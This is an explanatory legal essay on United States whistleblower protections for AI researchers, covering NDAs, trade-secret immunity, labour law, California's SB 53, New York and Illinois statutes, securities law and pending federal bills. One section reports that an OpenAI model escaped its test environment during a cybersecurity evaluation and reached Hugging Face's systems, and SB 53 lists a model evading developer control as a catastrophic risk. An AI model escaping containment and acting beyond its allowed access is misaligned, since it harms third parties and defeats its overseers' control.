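The law is less clear about someone who copies files before talking to a lawyer. The statute does not protect "the unlawful access of material by unauthorized means", and Pepper Hamilton (2019) doubted whether immunity for disclosing a secret also covers taking it. In 2016 a federal judge in Massachusetts let an insurer, Unum, pursue a claim against an employee who had removed documents and given them to his lawyer. The immunity was a defence, and the judge did not yet have the facts to decide whether it applied.

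A manager had more success in Pennsylvania in 2018. She sued her former employer for discrimination, and it responded by accusing her of revealing trade secrets to her own lawyer. Winston & Strawn's *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act* reports that the court found this court-ordered disclosure consistent with the exception. Wallerstein and Stabile's *Navigating whistleblower immunity for trade secret misappropriation* describes a later reading under which an employer can't escape the immunity by relying on state trade-secret law instead. This is encouraging for whistleblowers, but the manager was protected only after her employer had accused her and she had paid someone to respond.

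Criminal law is a smaller danger for someone who only wants to give a warning. Stealing trade secrets carries a maximum sentence of ten years, but prosecutors must show, among other things, that the person intended the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner. That describes an engineer who takes code to a rival far better than one who shows a regulator a test result.

### Talking with colleagues

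The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over their working conditions, even if they have no union. Section 7 gives them the right to engage in "concerted activities for the purpose of collective bargaining or other mutual aid or protection". The National Labor Relations Board, a federal agency, decides whether employers have violated the Act.

In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the Board applied this right to severance agreements. According to the Sixth Circuit's decision in *National Labor Relations Board v. McLaren Macomb* (2024), the case began when a Michigan hospital furloughed eleven employees and discussed severance terms with them directly, without consulting their union. To receive severance pay, the employees had to accept confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. If they broke those terms, the hospital could get an injunction and recover damages and its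 legal fees (*NLRB v. McLaren Macomb*). Perkins Coie (2026) summarises the Board's ruling as making it illegal merely to offer an agreement with overly broad terms of this kind, even if the employee never signs it and the employer never enforces it.

On appeal, the Sixth Circuit did not rule on the Board's new standard. Fredrikson, a law firm, concluded that the standard still bound the Board, and that employers who had committed another unfair labour practice were especially likely to lose.

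The decision seems to apply well to OpenAI's exit papers, but it leaves a large gap because the Act excludes supervisors, which generally means people who use their own judgment to hire, discipline or direct others on the employer's behalf. Courts also exclude managers who make company policy. The Act therefore probably covers a junior engineer but not the head of a safety team, who is more likely to know what the company's leaders were told. Job titles don't determine who is excluded, so a research lead who assigns work to three colleagues may not know whether she is covered.

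The subject of the complaint also matters. Researchers who compare their equity terms, or object together that a safety team is understaffed, are talking about their own working conditions. A warning that a model could help someone make a weapon is mainly about danger to the public, and the Board might not treat it as mutual aid between employees.

The Board may soon overturn the ruling. In February 2025 its acting general counsel withdrew guidance that had told regional offices to enforce the ruling, citing a backlog of cases. *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities* (Carey, 2026) confirmed that his successor, Crystal Carey, was asking the Board to overrule *McLaren Macomb* in a case called *Valley Radiology*, though she told regional offices to apply existing law in the meantime. The Board usually needs three votes to overturn a precedent, and a third Republican member joined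 in August 2026. Mondaq's *Relief May Soon Be On The Way For Employers Before The NLRB* predicts that she will get nearly all the reversals she wants.

In mid-October, Berman's *NY Severance Rules Persist Despite McLaren Macomb Threat* (2026) still described this as speculation about what the Board might do. According to Legal 500's *New NLRB Initiatives Signal Shifting Enforcement Priorities Under GC Carey* (2026), published on 19 November, precedents on the Republican members' list remain binding until the Board replaces them, but the general counsel can decline to prosecute a charge and nobody can review her decision. An employee with a good case under *McLaren Macomb* therefore needs help from a general counsel who thinks the Board decided *McLaren Macomb* wrongly.

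### California's rules

California law matters a great deal because OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids most non-competes, with exceptions such as the sale of a business. Since 2024 this rule has applied regardless of where or when the employee signed, and employees can sue a company that tries to enforce a void non-compete. A researcher who leaves an AI company in California can therefore usually join a rival the next day, but can't take the old company's secrets.

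Section 12964.5 of the state's Government Code also bars employers from using a severance agreement to stop a departing employee from discussing unlawful acts in the workplace, including harassment, discrimination, and any other conduct the employee reasonably believes is illegal. A non-disparagement clause must include wording that preserves this right. The employer must also tell the employee that they may consult a lawyer, and give them at least five business days to do so. OpenAI's seven-day deadline in 2024 was very close to the legal minimum, at least for agreements covered by this section.

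Unlike the SEC's rule, this protection isn't limited to conversations with an agency, so the employee could tell a newspaper about the harassment. But the section has an exception for settlements of claims that an employee has already filed, and it doesn't remove legal protection from trade secrets. It also doesn't cover disclosures about lawful conduct. If a company releases a dangerous model without breaking any law, a former employee who signed a non-disparagement clause can't rely on section 12964.5 to criticise the decision.

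### What a company can still enforce

Despite these limits, companies have a strong claim against a researcher who gives a real trade secret to the press, even with good intentions, because a reporter isn't an official or a lawyer. Bullock and Arnold note that the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would probably not cover disclosures to the media or to watchdog groups either. Encode, an advocacy group, warns in *Whistleblower Protections*, its guide for AI staff, that NDAs can't prevent people from reporting unlawful activity to the government, but that this is no "blanket license" to ignore them.

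The outcome depends on what the researcher shared, with whom, and which claim the company brings. The table below roughly outlines the outcomes for a researcher in California who signed both an NDA and a non-disparagement clause.

| What the researcher does | Trade-secret claim | Contract claim |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the SEC in confidence that the company misled investors about a test | Immunity should apply | Rule 21F-17 forbids the company to enforce the contract |
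| Tells an official in confidence about a dangerous but apparently lawful model | Immunity is doubtful without a suspected violation | Uncertain; a court may refuse on grounds of public policy |
| Gives a newspaper the details of a secret training method | Strong | Strong |
| Gives a newspaper an internal finding of no use to competitors | Probably weak | Possibly strong under the NDA |
| Criticises a lawful product launch using public facts | None | Depends on the clause, and on whether labour law protects the speaker |

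Some agencies have tried to reassure people in the uncertain cases. According to the Government Accountability Office, the Federal Trade Commission's competition staff wrote in 2023 that contract terms that impede its investigations are unenforceable. But the Commission has no statutory power to protect its informants from retaliation. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which handles many retaliation complaints, won't approve a settlement unless the employee remains free to report to the government.

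### How a lawsuit unfolds

A dispute usually begins with a letter in which the company's lawyers quote the contract, demand that the researcher stop speaking and return any documents, and set a deadline. They also tell the researcher to keep every relevant message, because destroying evidence would create a new legal problem. The letter costs the company very little, but the researcher needs a lawyer to judge how serious it is. Many disputes probably end here, with the researcher promising to stay quiet.

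If the researcher doesn't back down, the company can ask a judge for an injunction. The judge can issue a temporary order within days, before fully examining the evidence. The company has to show, among other things, that it will probably win the case and that money couldn't make up for the harm later. American courts are very reluctant to stop people from publishing, but they are more willing to protect a trade secret or hold someone to a promise of confidentiality.

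A judge may also order a search for copied files. In extraordinary circumstances, federal trade-secret law allows a court to seize a person's property before the person knows about the case. More often, the researcher has to give laptops, phones and account passwords to a forensic examiner. These devices may also hold family photographs, medical records and private conversations with colleagues.

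The next stage is discovery, when each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. It tends to be the most expensive part of a case before trial. For a claim under California's own trade-secret law, the company must first identify the secret with reasonable particularity, which makes it harder to sue over a vague grievance. The company may also have to produce the test results it wanted to hide, so a company with embarrassing files has a reason to threaten a lawsuit but never file it.

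Many contracts send disputes to arbitration, as OpenAI's exit papers did. Arbitration can be quicker than court and is usually private. Employees have had little success in resisting arbitration clauses. The Supreme Court held in 2018 that courts must enforce arbitration agreements even when they bar employees from bringing group claims. In August 2026 the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) upheld a supermarket's compulsory arbitration policy, which also contained confidentiality provisions. National Law Review's *NLRB Republican Majority and Ralphs Grocery* explains that the policy survived partly because it clearly preserved the right to complain to the NLRB. A company with an arbitration clause can often still go to court for an urgent injunction.

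Each side in an American case normally pays its own lawyers, even if it wins. Surveys by the American Intellectual Property Law Association have put the typical cost of a trade-secret case between several hundred thousand dollars and several million, depending on how much is at stake. However, a court can order a company that brought a trade-secret claim in bad faith to pay the employee's legal fees, though bad faith is hard to prove. If a contract gives only the company the right to recover its fees, California law extends the same right to the employee, so the fees clause in OpenAI's exit agreement could have required the company to pay a former employee's fees.

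California's anti-SLAPP law can end some cases early. (SLAPP stands for "strategic lawsuit against public participation", a suit intended to wear down a critic.) A defendant can ask the court to strike out a claim that arises from speech on a public issue, and the company must then show that its claim has some merit. In state court the request normally puts discovery on hold, and a defendant who succeeds recovers legal fees. The law would be a good defence for a former employee sued for repeating public facts.

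California's anti-SLAPP law is a much weaker defence for someone who broke a valid NDA. In *Navellier v. Sletten* (2002), the state's Supreme Court observed that a person who has validly agreed not to speak has in effect waived the law's protection. The law also doesn't apply to federal claims, so a company that sues under the Defend Trade Secrets Act can pursue that claim even if a judge strikes out the rest of its case.

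### AI companies in court

AI companies do sue people who leave. In August 2025, Elon Musk's xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, accusing him of copying confidential files about its Grok model before he took a job at OpenAI. A judge quickly issued a temporary order that limited his work at a competitor and gave xAI's side access to his devices. The next month, xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had recruited staff to obtain xAI's secrets. OpenAI said it had no interest in other labs' trade secrets. A judge dismissed that complaint in February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend it.

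These two suits concern alleged theft for a competitor's benefit, not safety warnings, so they are weak evidence of what an AI company would do to a researcher who took a test report to a regulator. Suing a suspected thief may improve a company's reputation among investors, whereas suing someone who has just warned of a catastrophe would draw attention to the warning. The published accounts of OpenAI's exit papers describe no lawsuits against former staff. The xAI cases still show how quickly a company can get a court order against an individual, and how soon that person can lose control of their phone.

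People outside a company can also be drawn into its lawsuits. In October 2025, Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI, a legal demand for his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI also subpoenaed several other nonprofits that had criticized it. The subpoenas were part of its litigation with Elon Musk, in which Encode had filed a brief opposing OpenAI's planned restructuring. OpenAI's Jason Kwon said that the company wanted to know who was funding its critics and whether Musk was involved. Encode denied that Musk funded it.

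A subpoena isn't an accusation, and a company that suspects a rival of secretly paying its critics has a fair reason to ask about their funding. But the request for messages with former employees went well beyond funding. A researcher who confides in an advocacy group can't assume the conversation will stay private, though conversations with a lawyer about legal advice normally stay private.

### A probable winner who stays silent

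All the numbers in this example are invented. A researcher with $600,000 in savings has left an AI company and wants to publish a warning. Her lawyer thinks there is a 20% chance that the company will sue. If it does, she has an 80% chance of winning, but her defence will cost $900,000. If she loses, she will also owe $2 million in damages.

If the company sues, her expected cost is $900,000 plus 20% of $2 million, or $1.3 million. The chance of a suit is 20%, so her expected cost from publishing is $260,000. The table compares this with two more favourable situations.

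| Situation | Expected cost of publishing | Cash needed to reach a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning; she pays her own lawyers | $260,000 | $900,000 |
| Certain to win; she pays her own lawyers | $180,000 | $900,000 |
| 80% chance of winning; the company repays her fees if she wins | $116,000 | $900,000 |

If she were certain to win, her expected cost would fall by less than a third, because most of it is the cost of defending herself. Reimbursing her legal fees would reduce it more. But in every row she runs out of money before the verdict unless someone lends her the difference or her lawyers agree to wait for payment. She may therefore have to settle a case she would have won, and the company would probably ask for her silence as part of the settlement.

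The model leaves out the possibility of an early anti-SLAPP victory, which could make her defence far cheaper, and the chance that the company might not dare to sue. It also leaves out the years she could lose to the case and the risk that other employers may not want to hire her. She gains very little personally from publishing, since any benefit of the warning goes mostly to other people. Someone who cares enough about them may publish anyway, as Kokotajlo risked his equity to keep his freedom to speak, but a system that relies on people like him will miss many warnings.

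In GAO's report, specialists said unclear or overly broad NDAs discourage people from coming forward even when no court would enforce them, because employees may not know they are unenforceable. Some said fear of an expensive legal battle also deters people, and two said the price of a first consultation with a lawyer can too. One thought being shut out of a whole field was worse than retaliation by a single employer. That seems a serious worry for anyone in frontier AI, where there are few employers.

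This evidence comes from interviews with officials at four agencies and specialists at six organisations, many of whom help whistleblowers or advise employers. GAO's finding is plausible and fits what former OpenAI staff have described. But GAO wasn't studying AI companies and didn't measure how many people stay silent, so the finding isn't an estimate of how many warnings NDAs suppress.

Sayidali and colleagues argue that the AI whistleblower bills before Congress, which would make NDAs unenforceable against people who report, help only those who have already taken the risk. They therefore want Congress to copy Rule 21F-17 and penalise companies for imposing the terms in the first place. In the example above, an unenforceable NDA improves the researcher's chance of winning, but she still needs $900,000. If her contract had never included the clause, the company's lawyers would have had much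 less to cite in their first letter.

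## Which warnings does United States law protect?

Even if a company can't enforce its NDA against a researcher, it can still fire her. Most American jobs are "at will", which means an employer can end them at any time for any reason the law doesn't forbid. A researcher who warns the government about a danger therefore needs a law that forbids her employer from punishing her for it.

Congress has passed such laws for aviation, nuclear power, mining, food safety and other industries, but Wilson and colleagues point out that it has passed none for AI. In 44 states an employee can sue over a dismissal that violates public policy, though courts have required the employee to identify a specific statute that the employer broke. AI researchers mostly depend on a few state statutes and two federal laws meant to protect investors.

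### California's general law

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code applies to almost every employer in the state, including OpenAI and Anthropic. An employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that her information discloses a violation of a statute or regulation (Counsel Stack, *California § 1102.5*). She can report it to a government or law enforcement agency, to someone with authority over her, or to a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The law protects her even if reporting problems is part of her job. This matters for safety researchers, because an employer might otherwise argue that an alarming test report was just ordinary work.

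Work Lawyers' guide for employees, *Labor Code § 1102.5, California’s Whistleblower Retaliation Law*, says an employee's report is protected even if a court later finds no violation, as long as her belief that there was one was objectively reasonable. Section 1102.5 also protects someone whom the employer wrongly suspects of being the source, and someone who refuses to take part in illegal activity. It generally doesn't protect independent contractors.

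In a case under section 1102.5, the employee first has to show that her report probably contributed to the decision to punish her, even if other reasons contributed too. The employer must then prove that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons. It has to prove this by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than the employee had to meet.

Suppose a company dismisses a researcher for poor work three weeks after she reports a violation. Since 2024, California law has presumed retaliation when an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of a report, so the company has to answer the accusation from the start. Its best evidence would be bad reviews written before the report. If it proves that it would have dismissed her anyway, she recovers nothing, and a California appeals court held in 2025 that she can't recover her legal fees either.

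An employee who wins can get her job back and recover lost pay, compensation for distress and her legal fees. The employer may also have to pay her a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation, and punitive damages if it acted with malice, oppression or fraud. She has three years to sue, or one year to complain to the state's Labor Commissioner.

The section gives little protection to someone who thinks her employer is behaving dangerously but lawfully. CSUDH's *Whistleblower Protection Act*, a California state university's notice to its staff, also lists unsafe working conditions among the things employees can report. But this category concerns dangers to employees, so it doesn't cover a model that helps a stranger build a weapon.

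### What SB 53 added

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. "Large frontier developers", those that also have annual revenue above $500 million, have extra duties.

SB 53 helps ordinary employees mainly by making more things illegal. Large frontier developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, explains that any employee who reports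 a breach of these duties can claim the protection of section 1102.5. If a company promised to run a certain test before each release and then skipped it, an engineer who knew could tell the Attorney General.

SB 53 also lets some employees report dangers even when no law has been broken. The text on FindLaw, a legal reference site, protects a "covered employee" who reasonably believes that the company's work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, arising from a catastrophic risk. Two definitions in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* greatly narrow this protection.

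A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thinks this definition probably includes most people whose work relates to AI safety, and perhaps everyone in information security, because theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident. A court might instead limit the definition to the few people who handle catastrophic risks. A researcher who trains models and comes across something alarming by chance could easily fall outside it. Late amendments to the bill narrowed eligibility, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

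A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
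- by evading the control of its developer or user.

LawAI objects that a danger to 49 people wouldn't qualify, and neither would hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents. A human-directed cyberattack of any size falls outside the list too. The definition is vague about probability. If a researcher thinks there is one chance in a thousand that a model will cause 10,000 deaths, the harm is large enough, but she can't tell from the statute whether a court would call the risk "material".

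Under SB 53, covered employees can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate. LawAI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives the companies' own incident reports, but an employee who reports a danger to it is protected only if she is also reporting a violation of law. SB 53 doesn't protect a warning to the public, even in an emergency.

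Large frontier developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the person who made the report every month. It must also share reports and responses with its officers and directors every quarter, except any whom the report accuses. An employee needs only good faith to use this channel but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. LawAI points out that an employee could therefore use the channel correctly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished her.

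SB 53 uses the same two-stage test as section 1102.5. It also lets an employee ask for an injunction while her case continues, and the judge must consider whether the company's conduct would deter her colleagues from speaking up. An appeal doesn't suspend the injunction. An early order to put her back at work could be worth more to her than damages at the end of the case if she can't afford years without a salary.

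Other remedies are weaker. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticised SB 53 for lacking its own time limit and a proper set of remedies. LawAI notes that the state penalty for retaliation is still $10,000 per violation, while a company can be fined up to $1 million for breaking SB 53's other rules. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $10,000 is 0.002% of that revenue. A lawsuit that the employee brings herself is a greater threat to the company.

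### New York and Illinois

New York's Labor Law section 740 protects more people than either California law and has no catastrophe threshold. According to FindLaw's copy, it covers current and former employees and independent contractors who reasonably believe that an activity, policy or practice breaks the law or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". They can tell a supervisor or a public body, which includes Congress, courts, regulators, police and the people who work for them. The law also protects someone who refuses to take part in the dangerous activity.

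Before 2022 the section protected only reports of violations that also endangered the public. According to a decision published by the New York courts, judges routinely dismissed claims in which the violation created no specific danger to public health. The legislature wanted to protect reports of other illegal acts, such as tax evasion, so it changed the section to cover reports of either a violation or a danger.

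The main condition is that an employee must usually make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor, and give the employer a reasonable chance to fix the problem, before going to a public body. She can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believes that the company would destroy evidence or that the supervisor already knows and won't act. A researcher whose safety report has gone unanswered for months could probably rely on the last exception, particularly if she kept a copy of the accompanying email.

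Section 740's rules on proof are less favourable to employees. An employer has a defence if it acted for other reasons, and it doesn't need clear and convincing evidence of them. An employee has two years to sue and can ask for a jury. She can win reinstatement (or future pay in its place), lost wages and benefits, legal fees, a civil penalty of up to $10,000, and punitive damages for willful or malicious conduct. A judge can make her pay the employer's legal fees if her claim had no basis. Retaliation also includes threatening to report someone to the immigration authorities, a rule that could help the many AI researchers who work on visas.

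New York's RAISE Act, a frontier AI law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, has no whistleblower section comparable to SB 53's. It will still help whistleblowers indirectly. It requires developers to report safety incidents, so an employee who reveals that her company hid one will be reporting a violation covered by section 740.

Illinois also protects some warnings about dangers that break no law. Since January 2025, its general Whistleblower Act has covered employees who in good faith tell the government or a supervisor about a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. Researchers employed in Illinois have this protection regardless of what SB 315, the state's frontier AI measure, adds.

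### Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron, protects employees of publicly traded companies who report what they reasonably believe to be mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of SEC rules, or fraud against shareholders. It covers reports to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress.

An employee must first complain to the Labor Department within 180 days. If the department hasn't made a final decision within 180 days of her complaint, she can move the case to federal court and have a jury decide it. The burden of proof resembles California's, and the Supreme Court held in *Murray v. UBS* (2024) that she doesn't have to prove that her employer meant to retaliate. She can win her job back, lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. An employer can't use an earlier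 arbitration agreement to keep the case out of court.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers more money than Sarbanes-Oxley but protects fewer reports. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court limited the act's protection from retaliation to people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who tells only her manager is not protected. An employee who wins her case receives double back pay, and she can go straight to court. She may also earn a share of the penalties if her information leads to a large enough case. But a federal appeals court held in 2014 that Dodd-Frank claims, unlike Sarbanes-Oxley claims, can be forced into arbitration.

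Dodd-Frank can protect someone at a private company, since private companies can defraud their investors too. Sarbanes-Oxley mostly applies to public companies, so it already covers American researchers at Google, Meta and Microsoft. If a private AI company goes public, its staff gain the same protection when its registration with the SEC takes effect. They can then report suspected fraud internally without having to tell the SEC first.

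A stock market listing would also give employees more to report. A public company has to describe its main risks to investors and keep those descriptions up to date. If it claimed to test every model before release but didn't, an employee could report possible fraud. But she would still have to present a danger to the public as a deception of shareholders. If the company openly told investors that its next model might be uncontrollable, neither Act would protect an employee who repeated this to a regulator.

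### A warning before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues ask whether the law would have protected an employee who had seen the risk beforehand and reported it to the government.

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at OpenAI in San Francisco helped run the evaluations. In June she told her manager that the models might be able to escape. He did nothing, so she wrote to a federal agency, and OpenAI dismissed her.

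Her claim under section 1102.5 is difficult because a poorly isolated test environment isn't obviously illegal. A break-in to another company's computers could be illegal, but it hadn't happened yet. Her best argument would be that OpenAI had published a safety plan under SB 53 and wasn't following it. She would have a good claim if the plan promised secure testing, but might not if it was vague on the matter.

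SB 53's protection for reports of danger fits better in one respect, since the law lists "evading the control of its frontier developer" as a catastrophic risk. Her work on evaluations would probably make her a covered employee. But she would need reasonable cause to believe that an escape could injure more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion, and OpenAI's lawyers would point out that nothing of the kind happened. Baker Botts observes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (November 2026) that no incident the leading labs have recently disclosed caused damage on that scale. The lack of damage shouldn't settle the matter, because the test is what she could reasonably believe in June, but a judge who knows the outcome may find her fears exaggerated.

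In New York she would not have to meet that threshold, and she had already told her manager. She would still have to show a danger to public health or safety. A model running uncontrolled on the internet could attack a hospital, but the company might argue that the likely harm is limited to stolen data and repair costs.

The word "specific" could also be a problem. The model got out through a vulnerability that nobody had known about, so she could only have warned that the isolation was too weak for such a capable model. An engineer would find that warning useful, but a court might find it too general.

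| Law | Would it protect her? | What decides the case |
|---|---|---|
| California section 1102.5 | Uncertain | Whether she reasonably believed that OpenAI was breaking its published safety plan or another law |
| California SB 53, danger report | Uncertain | Whether she could reasonably foresee more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| New York section 740, if she worked there | Probably | Whether an escape was a specific danger to public safety |
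| Illinois Whistleblower Act, if she worked there | Probably | The same question, with a good-faith standard of belief |
| New York RAISE Act | No | It wasn't yet in force |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | No | OpenAI had no publicly traded shares |
| Dodd-Frank | Only if she told the SEC | Whether she reasonably believed that OpenAI had misled investors about its testing |
| Federal Whistleblower Protection Act | No | It covers government employees |
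| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if Congress had passed it | Probably | Whether the danger was specific and OpenAI had failed to respond to it |

After the break-in, she would have had more to report, such as any misleading account of it. LawAI makes a similar criticism of SB 53, which requires companies to report critical safety incidents but doesn't specifically protect employees who warn that one may be coming. A warning is most useful before the incident, when the employee has the weakest claim to protection.

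### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. BillTrack50, a site that tracks legislation, lists three Republican senators, including Grassley, and four Democratic senators as sponsors. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu introduced a companion bill in the House.

The U.S. Senate bill *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation". An AI security vulnerability is a security lapse that could let someone acquire advanced AI technology, for example by stealing a model's weights. An AI violation is a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

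The employee can tell a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, any member or committee of Congress, her supervisor, or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem. Unlike in New York, she can go to the government first. She needs only a reasonable belief, but it must include the belief that the company has failed to respond appropriately to the danger. If she writes to a regulator an hour after a bad test result, the company could argue that it hadn't yet had time to respond.

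The bill applies to any employer in interstate commerce, not only frontier developers, so a nurse could use it to report a dangerous AI system in a hospital. It excludes common products that contain some AI, such as word processors.

Under the bill, as under Sarbanes-Oxley, an employee would start with the Labor Department and could take her case to a jury in federal court if there was no final decision after 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, double back pay with interest, and damages that include her legal fees. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first. Unlike the SEC's programme, the bill offers no reward for information.

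An employee may have much less time to act than the six years that Legal 500 highlights. That limit applies to the lawsuit, but she must first complain to the Labor Department under the procedure in the aviation whistleblower law, which allows only 90 days. An employee who spent four months looking for a lawyer might therefore lose her claim. Congress could prevent this by writing a longer deadline for the first complaint into the bill.

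### Other proposals in Congress

In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so an amendment that survives negotiations between the two chambers is likely to become law. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment added protection for contractors, but Grassley's original text already names independent contractors.

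The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft in the House, contains its own whistleblower protections. It would also freeze state AI laws for three years. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against the freeze, warning that technology companies would use it to challenge state measures in court.

Anthropic has shared a draft bill with members of Congress that would require the largest AI developers to protect whistleblowers, test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents. Baker Botts describes it as an early, private draft, and the firm's summary doesn't specify whom the whistleblower terms would cover or what an employee who won a claim would receive. The draft builds on Anthropic's June 2026 framework, which would apply only to developers of very large models, and only if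 their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Anthropic's draft would therefore cover far fewer employers than Grassley's bill.

It would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. This could affect whistleblowers even if Congress left every state whistleblower law alone. Californian employees can report violations of a safety plan because SB 53 makes violating the plan illegal. If a federal law cancelled that duty without a similar replacement, they would no longer have a violation to report. If Congress replaced it with an equivalent federal duty, section 1102.5 would still protect them, because it also covers violations of federal law.

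The FRONTIER Act, another House bill, raises the same problem. It would stop states from imposing their own duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Lau and colleagues describe a revision by Representative Lori Trahan that would override only state laws weaker than the federal law.

Senate negotiators have discussed a more direct way to outlaw dangerous conduct. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) describes a possible "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. An employee who thought the steps unreasonable could then report a violation of law, which would greatly narrow the gap in section 1102.5.

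### Where the bills stood in December 2026

None of these federal proposals had become law by the start of December 2026. Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent in late September but failed. That procedure skips debate and a recorded vote, but a single senator can block it by objecting, so the failure is weak evidence of how the Senate would vote.

Twenty-two groups wrote in support of Grassley's bill to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for it, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by Senator Grassley's office. BillTrack50's May 2026 record showed no formal action since Grassley introduced the bill and the Senate referred it to that committee.

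The defence bill was still unfinished on 1 December, when Lau and colleagues described efforts to add chip export restrictions to it. The proposed whistleblower amendment could still be added, but it may not make the final text. Any bill not passed before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Democrats will then control both chambers, and four of the seven Senate sponsors are Democrats, so a new version may get a hearing. President Trump may be a bigger obstacle. In September he suggested he wouldn't sign new AI rules, because existing powers were adequate. He may see a whistleblower bill differently, since it wouldn't regulate how companies build their models. If he vetoed it, Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. If every seat were filled, every member voted and all Democrats voted in favour, that would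 still require at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

The White House has already opposed a Utah bill on frontier AI that would have given whistleblowers a right to sue. The bill passed a state House committee without dissent, but the White House called it "unfixable" and it died in the state Senate. The White House objected to the whole bill, which also required safety plans and incident reports, so the episode doesn't show that it opposes protection for whistleblowers.

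### Gagging clauses, outside testers and equity

Sayidali and colleagues support Grassley's bill but think it leaves three gaps. One is that, unlike the SEC's Rule 21F-17, the bill doesn't punish a company for imposing a gagging clause, though it does stop a contract from waiving an employee's rights.

California's SB 53 already goes further for some employees. It forbids a frontier developer even to "enter into" a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure. Congress could copy this wording for everyone the federal bill protects. It would also have to choose an agency to enforce the ban and set a penalty large enough to deter developers, because a researcher who has signed and stayed quiet is unlikely to sue.

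The bill also has a gap for people whom the AI company doesn't pay. AI companies rely on outsiders to look for flaws in their models, including unpaid academics and invited "red-teamers", who deliberately try to make a model misbehave. A company can close their accounts if it dislikes what they find. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays the worker, so it would protect a paid red-teamer but not a volunteer doing the same tests. An employee of an outside evaluator would also have trouble claiming protection if the AI company retaliated by cutting off her access, because the evaluator pays her salary.

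This gap is harder to close than the one about contracts. Sayidali and colleagues accept that breaking the terms of service can be a fair reason to cut off someone's access. If the law protected every outside tester, a hacker could attack a model, report one flaw to the government and claim that the company had no right to block him. Congress could limit protection to testers whom the company had invited, but that would leave independent researchers unprotected. Anthropic's draft would instead require registered outside evaluators to tell the Commerce Department about certain imminent risks within 72 hours. An evaluator with a legal duty to report is in a stronger position than a volunteer, but would still need protection if the company ended the contract.

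The remaining gap is equity. The bill forbids discrimination "in any other manner" in the terms of employment or post-employment, and a court could well decide that this covers cancelling vested shares. The court might be less sure that it covers excluding someone from a tender offer. Sayidali and colleagues also worry that a court could treat the value of a private company's shares as speculative.

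Suppose, using invented figures, that a researcher earns $400,000 a year and has vested units worth $3 million. Her employer fires her for a protected report and cancels the units, and she is out of work for a year. Double back pay comes to $800,000. If the court won't value the units or order the company to return them, she wins her case but is still $2.6 million worse off than if she had kept her job and her equity.

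Sayidali and colleagues propose a sentence expressly listing equity clawbacks as retaliation. It would help the researcher in this example, but it probably wouldn't have helped Daniel Kokotajlo. OpenAI threatened his equity because he wouldn't sign its exit papers, not because he had reported anything to the government. To protect someone in his position, Congress would also have to forbid companies from making vested equity depend on a promise of silence.

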